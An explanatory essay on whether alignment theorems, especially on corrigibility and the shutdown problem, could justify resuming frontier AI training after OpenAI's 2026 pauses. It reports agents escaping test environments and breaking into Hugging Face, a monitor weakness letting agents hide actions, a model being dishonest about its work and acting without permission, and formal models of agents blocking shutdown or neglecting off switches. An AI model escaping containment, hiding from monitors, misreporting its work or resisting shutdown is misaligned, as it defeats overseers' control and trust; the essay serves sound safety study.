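# Whether theoretical alignment results could settle a decision to resume frontier AI training

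## What would it mean for a theorem to settle a resumption decision?

Frontier training means training the most capable current AI models. A developer adjusts a very large neural network over long computing runs until it predicts data well and earns high rewards on set tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused this work in September 2026 because of a security incident, and some legislators and researchers want longer pauses, imposed by statute or treaty. Any halt short of a permanent ban leads to a resumption decision, which is the choice of whether to restart frontier training and on what terms.

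Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and its theoretical branch uses mathematical models and aims for proofs. Proofs appeal to anyone deciding whether to resume training, because experts can agree that a proof is correct even when they agree on little else about AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty whose parties would list open problems, much as the Millennium Prize Problems do for pure mathematics, and treat the solutions as a foundation for safe AI development.

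### Who decides, and between which options

Either a company or a government may make the decision. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar have introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which neither chamber has passed. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) puts the bill's general threshold for an advanced system at 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

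Or the parties to a treaty may have to decide together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft of such a treaty. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

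These decision-makers can resume fully, resume within limits, or stay halted. To resume within limits, a company can train without internet access, for example, or treaty parties can raise a cap on computing power in steps. In the paper's scenario, Finke envisions the treaty ending through such stepwise increases. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition. Some people want no termination condition for the most capable systems. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts OpenAI, which has described raising limits gradually as safety techniques improve, with Sanders, who wants to prohibit superintelligence permanently.

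### Theorems, formal models and trained networks

A theorem is a statement that follows from stated assumptions, and a proof is the chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the statement. For example, the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees assumes that the surface is flat. A triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The proof is still correct, but its assumption fails on a globe, so the theorem does not apply to triangles there.

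Theorems about AI safety are usually about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of an agent and its environment. In a common kind of model, the agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average number. Because the theorist writes down the utility function, she can work out exactly what the agent would do.

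Nobody writes down a utility function for a trained network. Scher and colleagues explain that automated training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights, from which the network's behaviour emerges; no one can adjust the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal, or state with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. So a theorem about a utility-maximising agent applies to a trained network only if the network resembles that agent in the respects the proof relies on. The proof does not establish that resemblance, which is a question of fact about the network.

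A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown and does not undermine the means of carrying them out. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work that introduced the notion, describes a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite rational agents' default incentives to resist. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than a specification of all human values. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. An impossibility theorem proves that no method can meet a stated set of requirements. Such a theorem would count in favour of staying halted, whereas most of the results that theorists hope for would count in favour of resuming training.

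### Settling, shifting and licensing

A theoretical result settles a resumption decision if reasonable decision-makers who disagreed beforehand would now act alike. A result that convinces only those already inclined to restart does not meet this standard. The standard is demanding, and whether a result meets it depends on the people as well as the mathematics. Finke expects that some signatories of a treaty would hold stronger beliefs about AI risk than others, and that the signatories might collectively be more or less cautious than any council of experts they appointed.

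A result can do less than this and still matter. It shifts the decision if it changes the estimated risk enough to change some decision-makers' minds or how much other evidence they ask for. It justifies a limited restart if its assumptions plausibly hold for some systems but not others. For example, a proof that covered only models with no outside connections would support training those models but leave open what to do about the rest.

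Mathematical conditions should appeal to treaty drafters because the correctness of a published proof is about as verifiable as anything gets. Two of the qualities Finke wants in a relaxation condition are accuracy (it should track whether the risks have really fallen) and verifiability (all parties should be able to tell when someone has met it). Finke observes that these generally conflict, since progress in research is hard to determine unambiguously. A condition that requires a proof could be easy to verify and still be inaccurate, because a proof can be correct even if the risks haven't fallen. Finke also warns that companies with money at stake would put substantial effort into satisfying a condition whatever its intent, and a theorem proved under convenient assumptions could satisfy the letter of a badly drafted one. Finke does not present any of the preparedness conditions in the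 sketch, including provable guarantees, as sufficient on its own.

### A bound on the risk

A short piece of probability theory makes the problem with assumptions precise. Let X stand for a catastrophe that follows from the restart, and let A stand for the theorem's being sound in practice: every assumption holds for the real system, and the proof has no error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, build their analysis of catastrophic risk on the identity

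P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A),

where the upright bar means "given that" and ¬A means "not A". Suppose the theorem caps the chance of catastrophe at *e* when its assumptions hold. Suppose they fail with probability *q*, and that the chance of catastrophe is *h* when they fail. Then

total risk ≤ *e*(1 − *q*) + *hq*.

If *e* is one in a million, *q* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.2, the first term is 0.0000009 and the second is 0.02, so the bound is about 2%, some twenty thousand times the figure in the theorem. The values of *e*, *q* and *h* are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

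| *e* | *q* | *h* | Bound on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0001% |
| one in a billion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0000% |
| one in a thousand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.09% |
| one in a million | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0001% |
| one in a million | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2001% |

Making the theorem a thousand times stronger changes the risk bound only in the fourth decimal place, while halving *q* halves the risk. If a decision-maker tolerates a risk of at most *t*, the bound requires *q* ≤ (*t* − *e*)/(*h* − *e*), which is close to *t*/*h* when *e* is tiny. Someone who tolerates 1% therefore needs *q* to be no more than about 0.05. Scher and colleagues would ask for much less risk. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that societies take stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. If one reads this roughly as a tolerance of 0.1%, *q* has to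 fall to about 0.005.

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants know the same arithmetic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a claim, held with 99% confidence, that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and allows a failure rate of one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The bound is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times worse than the claim, and the paper notes that proving an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would not improve the bound in early operation. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) covers the case where the assessor assumes nothing about what happens if the claim fails. That amounts to setting *h* at 1, and the bound becomes *q* + *e* − *qe*. When *q* is 0.1, the bound is just over 10%. Meeting a tolerance of 1% requires *q* below 0.01.

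### What goes into *q*

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. For a mathematical result, the calculation is the proof. Other mathematicians can check it, and software can check a suitably written proof line by line. The theory and the model are harder to check. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7. Checking their arithmetic would not have caught this omission, which made the bomb yield 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

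Particle physics offers a closer example, because people there also had to decide whether to switch on a machine that some feared might destroy the world. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put one such risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, which is far larger than the risk estimate. The safety case did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that no one would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had run for five years before two researchers found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected estimate was still very low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) draws the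 same lesson for the later Large Hadron Collider, where most of the upper bound on the risk comes from the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

Doubts about separate assumptions also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. The 1% tolerance in the example above also required 95% confidence. If a theorem rested on seven independent assumptions and a decision-maker were 95% sure of each, *q* would be about 0.3 and the bound about 6%.

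Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to arguments in which every link must hold, and that several diverse arguments for one claim could do better. Ord and colleagues agree that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If the assumptions of two theorems each fail with probability 0.1, and fail independently, both sets fail only one time in a hundred, and the illustrative risk drops to about 0.2%. Independence is difficult to achieve, because two proofs that both describe a trained network as a maximiser of some utility function would tend to fail together.

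Experience can also reduce *q*, and a limited restart is useful because it provides that experience. Bishop and colleagues show that accident-free operation raises confidence in a safety claim, but slowly. An assessor who starts 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses needs 1,000 uses without an accident before believing that it fails at most once in 10,000. Aviation can build up such a record because it can continue after a crash. In frontier training, each new model differs from the last, so a good record with smaller models supports the theorem's assumptions for larger ones only to the extent that the models are alike.

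### Why two people can accept the proof and still disagree

Ord and colleagues concede that they cannot give accurate values for *q* and *h*. To the objection that a formula fed with guesses can justify any conclusion, they reply that even crude values are enough to change how one reads a very low risk estimate. They also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since no argument that an act is safe is certain. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Restarting frontier training is different for those who think it has a plausible route to catastrophe, although staying halted also has drawbacks, including the loss of the benefits that Finke counts as forgone.

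A theorem can still greatly reduce someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose somebody put the risk of a restart at 20% before the proof and keeps that figure for the case where the assumptions fail. With *q* at 0.1, their estimate falls to 2%. But the theorem settles the decision only if *hq* falls below *t* for everyone concerned, each using their own numbers. For example, one treaty party might tolerate a risk of 1% and put *q* at 0.02 and *h* at 0.2. Its estimated risk is 0.4%, so it would restart. Another might tolerate only 0.1% and put *q* at 0.3 and *h* at 0.5, which gives a risk of 15%. Both accept every line of the proof, but the second would have to lower its *q* to 0.002 before it would agree to restart. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates how much confidence a decision requires from how much the argument provides, and these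 two parties differ on both. The tolerances are matters of policy that no theorem could change, and a theorist can hope to influence mostly *q*.

The bound assumes that *e* caps the chance of catastrophe, but a theorem may prove something narrower. For example, a proof that an agent always shuts down on command gives a value for *e* only with the further premise that a person would notice the danger in time and give the command. A property's name can hide how narrow the result is, since a paper may define "corrigible" by a formula that matches the word's ordinary meaning only in certain situations. Finke recommends that the conditions for relaxing a treaty address catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society as well as AI systems that escape control. Proving corrigibility would not rule out misuse, because a perfectly corrigible system obeys whoever holds the shutdown button, and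 that person may be using the system to build a weapon.

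## What conditions for resuming have been set, and what ended the pauses of 2026?

Whether a proof could end a halt depends partly on the conditions for resuming. A theorem has a formal role from the start if the people who impose the halt demand a proof of safety, but it might change nothing if they ask for a working regulator. Current proposals include both kinds of condition. OpenAI ended its 2026 pauses on its own judgement of its security, without a proof or a regulator.

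### Exit conditions in the proposals

The most explicit demand for proof comes from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a treaty to stop development of the largest general-purpose models, including any that developers expect to surpass GPT-4, a model from 2023. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group suggests that development should resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". The condition responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that concern about AI could grow until all development becomes taboo and humanity never gets the benefits. A stated condition for resuming would guard against that, unless an impossibility theorem showed that nobody could meet it. The pause would then amount to a permanent ban.

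PauseAI words its condition in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is a pause until "we can prove AI can be built safely". Someone could prove that a safe design exists without having any way to check whether the next training run follows it, whereas a provably safe system comes with its own guarantee. PauseAI also writes that nobody should unpause until there is broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. If consensus is the test, a proof is neither necessary nor sufficient, since experts might be convinced by experiments, or might accept a proof and still dispute its assumptions. Taken together, PauseAI's statements make a proof necessary but leave the final judgment to experts and voters.

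Researchers would probably struggle to meet such a strict condition without new models to study, so PauseAI would approve certain training runs to let them learn from bigger systems whose safety they can assure. PauseAI calculates that if the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year halt and 256 times faster after a twenty-year halt. If the halt were lifted all at once, a theory that researchers had checked only on small networks would immediately have to hold for much larger ones. PauseAI also wants to pause the relevant hardware improvements.

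The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, along with public buy-in. It doesn't require a proof. A proof could help produce the consensus, but it wouldn't directly produce the buy-in. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI aims to prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence, which implies that creating it might one day not be premature. An Executive Council of governments would run the agreement, so a theorem would presumably matter only as far as it persuaded the Council's members.

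Sanders and Casar's pause would last only until the new agency had its rules and reviews in place, so a proof about AI would be neither necessary nor sufficient to end it. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and a company might later offer a theorem about shutdown as part of its evidence in a review.

The bill also bans superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar state no condition for lifting that ban. Their definition covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Both tests concern a system's capabilities, regardless of how it is disposed to behave. A superintelligence that could be proven to always obey its operators would therefore still be illegal, and the agency would supervise its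 destruction.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models and not cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour achieves a certain concrete milestone", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* quotes him. Training could continue below the limits. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one milestone he suggests is an alternative to the present systems that search a model's reasoning steps for signs of unwanted behaviour. That would be an engineering advance, and a proof would count only if the companies included one in the milestone.

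Pachocki would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is calculated from the cross-entropy loss, *L*, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the perplexity is *e*^*L*. Exame reports that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If those are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki extrapolates that new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He has not said where the first limit should be.

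A perplexity limit, like a condition that requires a proof, can be precise and still miss the danger. Companies test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the initial prediction stage. Pachocki wants to combine several measurements for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but the essay contained no announcement of an agreement between companies. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

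OpenAI has stated a separate condition for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop better AI systems without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that the choice must depend on its "ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices". A proof could be relevant to human control, but the condition would still require democratic choices.

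None of these proposals treats a proof as sufficient, and only PauseAI's treats one as necessary.

| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Role of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Provably safe AI is possible, and there is broad technical and democratic consensus | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Relevant to the consensus |
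| MIRI's draft treaty | Creating superintelligence is no longer premature | Relevant to the governments' judgement |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | An agency with rules and model reviews | Neither necessary nor sufficient; possible evidence in a review |
| Sanders and Casar, ban on superintelligence | None stated | None |
| Pachocki's common limits | A milestone in understanding and monitoring | Relevant if the milestone calls for one |
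| OpenAI on autonomous self-improvement | Safety, human control and democratic choice | Relevant to safety and control |

### How OpenAI's pauses ended

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely restart. For two weeks OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring.

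When OpenAI announced all this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, partly for a different reason. The company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" and was looking for it experimentally, in smaller training runs and evaluations. This halt came closer than any of the others to the question that alignment theory addresses. Experiments on smaller runs leave open whether the largest run would produce a model that behaves the same way.

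OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days before training restarted on 1 October, so it began on 20 September.

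OpenAI explained its decision to resume training on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company cited security testing, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems. It had assigned teams of its own AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for services such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the faults it found and resumed frontier training without internet access, a restriction it intends to keep until it considers its safeguards adequate.

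The testers found no easy way onto the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from OpenAI's monitors, according to the statement that The Tribune quotes. There could still be routes that take effort, that the monitors would notice, or that the testers missed. A failed search is evidence that no way out exists, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers looked. A proof would rule out every way out that can be described in its model of the system, but not those that the model omits.

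Outsiders had confirmed little of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The weaknesses were separate from the faults OpenAI repaired during the pause, but they matter to the restart because OpenAI relied on monitoring as well as isolation.

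OpenAI did not cite a theorem among its reasons for restarting, so a company that acts on its own judgement evidently doesn't need one, but it would be a mistake to infer much more. The question in the September pause was whether a model could get out of its training environment, which depends mainly on software and networks. A theorem about an agent's goals would not have answered it, and eleven days is very little time to develop a new theory. There was also no disagreement between parties to settle, because OpenAI imposed the halt, judged the evidence and lifted the halt itself. It published its reasons three weeks after training had resumed. Under a treaty, governments that distrust one another would have to agree on the restart, so a proof that each could check for itself would be more useful to them than to a company deciding alone.

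The terms of the restart also suggest that OpenAI left the alignment question open. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It resumed training by making safety depend less on alignment. This approach suits training better than deployment, since most users want a model to act on the outside world.

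OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, over alignment problems. The model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to press reports quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI did not need a theorem to act on those results. One clear deception refutes the claim that a model is always honest, but no number of clean tests can establish how it would behave in other situations. A decision to stop can therefore rest on a few bad results, while a decision to restart needs a general claim about future behaviour, which theory might help to support.

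### Where a proof fits in a safety case

OpenAI has begun to say what should support that general claim. On 28 September, three days before the restart, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Safety cases often concern the release of a finished product, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes training.

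OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. By 18 November the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release. Thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would be enough.

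The author of a safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones, until there is evidence that supports each of them directly. Consider a hypothetical case for restarting a single training run. The broad claim is that the run poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and three narrower claims support it:

- **Containment:** the model cannot reach outside systems during training.
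- **Monitoring:** if it does reach them, staff will notice in time and order a shutdown.
- **Shutdown:** if staff order a shutdown, the model will comply.

Now suppose a theorist has proved that every agent with properties A₁, A₂ and A₃ complies with shutdown orders. In symbols, for every agent *x*,

A₁(*x*) ∧ A₂(*x*) ∧ A₃(*x*) → S(*x*),

where ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and S(*x*) means that *x* complies. The theorem belongs under the shutdown claim. To apply it to a particular network *n*, the developer has to add three further claims, A₁(*n*), A₂(*n*) and A₃(*n*), to the safety case. These might be that the network has preferences of the kind the theorem describes, that it recognises a shutdown order as one, and that further training leaves both of these facts unchanged. The last would be especially awkward in a case for training. Each training step alters the network, so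 the assumptions have to hold throughout the run, including at stages when nobody has tested it.

Each added claim needs evidence such as behavioural tests, monitoring records or measurements of the network's internal activity. OpenAI already collects these kinds of evidence. The proof shows that compliance follows from the assumptions and identifies which properties to test for. Without it, the developer could still test compliance directly, but would have less reason to expect the results to hold in new situations.

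How much the proof lowers the risk depends on the rest of the case. Let *c* be the chance that containment fails, *m* the chance that staff then notice and give the order in time, and *s* the chance that the model complies. Suppose that a catastrophe happens if the model gets out and nobody stops it. If the three chances are independent, the risk is

*c*(1 − *ms*).

The values in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

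| Change to the safety case | *c* | *m* | *s* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.73% |
| Theorem, with good evidence for its assumptions | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.30% |
| Compliance certain | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25% |
| Better monitoring, no theorem | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.55% |
| Containment twice as reliable, no theorem | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.36% |

The theorem more than halves the risk here, which is slightly better than making containment twice as reliable. But no result about shutdown can bring the risk below 0.25%, because a model that escapes unnoticed is never ordered to shut down.

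It is optimistic to assume that the safeguards fail independently. A model capable enough to break out may also be good at hiding from its monitors, so the first two safeguards could fail together. A theorem about shutdown would be most valuable if it held at any level of capability. Developers have to test containment again for each more capable model, but they would not need to prove such a theorem again. They would still have to check its assumptions for each new network.

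Some criticism of safety cases for frontier AI comes from people who work on safety assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of these safety cases. Its definition requires a safety case to be defensible and to apply to a given context, and there are questions about whether OpenAI's plans meet either requirement.

It is hard to know whether an argument is defensible until someone with no stake in it has attacked it. OpenAI currently both makes the argument and judges it, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman wants frontier developers to agree on norms for evaluating frontier models and probing their safety cases. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.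 Outside reviewers would need access to the network and its training records to check a theorem's assumptions.

A safety case for training without internet access doesn't apply to training with it, so OpenAI will need a new argument if it restores the connection.

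## Why is it hard to specify an agent that accepts shutdown?

The hypothetical safety case for a training run could use a theorem that every agent with certain properties complies with shutdown orders. Researchers have looked for such a theorem since at least 2015, but much of what they have proved is discouraging. Agents designed in several natural ways would try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button or to get them to press it.

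### The requirements of 2015

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require at least four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it must repair the fault or at least report it. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. If an agent is meant to act with significant autonomy, failing to make it corrigible seems to them "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". A decision-maker who agreed would not restart training aimed at such agents until somebody had succeeded.

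Soares and colleagues then turn to a smaller puzzle, the shutdown problem. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
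5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Simple programs don't pose this problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them. The problem arises with agents that know they can be shut down and can act to prevent it, for instance by disabling the shutdown button, copying themselves to another server or persuading the programmers not to use the button. Such an agent need not have feelings about shutdown. Saying that it wants or prefers something is shorthand for how it acts.

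### Compensating the agent

Suppose an agent's utility function assigns 10 to finishing a task and 0 to shutting down early, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 5. If it can block the button for certain by giving up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility is 9, so it blocks the button. It would do the same for any loss of less than 5.

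An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down on command. The table shows what happens at three levels of reward, assuming that the agent can always cause a button press and that doing so also lowers its utility by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Cause a press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave alone |
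| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 | Cause a press |

If the reward for shutdown is below 8, the agent blocks the button, and if it is above 12, the agent gets itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to manipulate the button will prevent a press if the reward is low enough and cause one if it is high enough. The second fault could be as dangerous as the first, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

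The safe range narrows as manipulation gets easier. If manipulation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01 instead of 1, the reward has to lie between 9.98 and 10.02. More capable agents would presumably find manipulation easier, so the programmers would need to set the reward most precisely for the agents they understand least. LessWrong's entry *utility indifference* explains that a fixed number couldn't be that precise, because the programmers can't foresee how well the agent could do with its best available plan. The right number also changes over time. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery has a new reason to stay on.

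Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed adjusting the reward automatically. The entry calls his report the first proposed solution to the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, *U*ₙ is the agent's normal utility function and *U*ₛ rates how properly it shuts down. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action *a*, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a compensation

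*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*],

where E stands for the expected value. In the example the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. The agent now expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't pay even 0.01 to block it. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when told to, and that until then it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure nobody will press the button.

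An agent that is sure nobody will press the shutdown button has no reason to keep it working. If the wire has frayed and repairing it lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent gets 9.99 by repairing it and 10 by ignoring it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop on command also lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that *U*ₛ assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which they keep running. If the agent leaves out the stop function, its compensation after a press rises from 10 to 1,010, which exactly cancels the loss. The agent therefore gains 0.01 by leaving the function out, however large the penalty. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the actual shutdown of the agent and its subagents, and this agent would obey while its machines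 kept running.

Compensation also gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose the agent receives a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the compensation formula gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so it builds the arm. By the same logic, it would remove a device that pressed the button after good news, or try to change programmers who tended to press it then.

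Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating expectations might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about protecting the shutdown machinery, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to a button press also compensates it for damaging its own off switch. Armstrong's original version avoids that failure, but his agent acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles. The fourth and fifth conditions are also in tension, since it is unclear how much of its normal goal an agent should sacrifice to stay easy to shut down. An agent willing to sacrifice all of it might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that its button works.

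### Making the agent unsure what people want

Programmers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want. Soares and colleagues argue that designing an agent to allow for this would not be enough to make it accept correction. They imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction but that doesn't know what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about how to produce satisfaction, so it doesn't treat a protest as evidence that it has the wrong goal.

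*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) obtained a positive result by making the human's objection matter to the robot's goal. That goal is whatever the human really wants, which the robot knows only roughly. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off, an outcome worth 0 to both of them.

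Suppose a robot thinks that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A rational human allows the action if it is good and presses the off switch if it is bad, so waiting for the human yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain comes from the information in the human's choice. If the robot regarded the switch press as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

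People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *p*, waiting yields

0.6(1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4*p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*,

which is less than 2 once *p* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the robot is *r* sure that the action is good, with *r* at least one half, it prefers waiting only when *p* < 1 − *r*. The robot defers only as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 90% confidence it tolerates an error rate below 10%, and at 99% confidence one below 1%. This is harmless if the confidence is justified. But a robot that is confidently wrong will override the human in just the cases for which people want an off switch.

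Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value *u* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

*σ*² E[π′(*u*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

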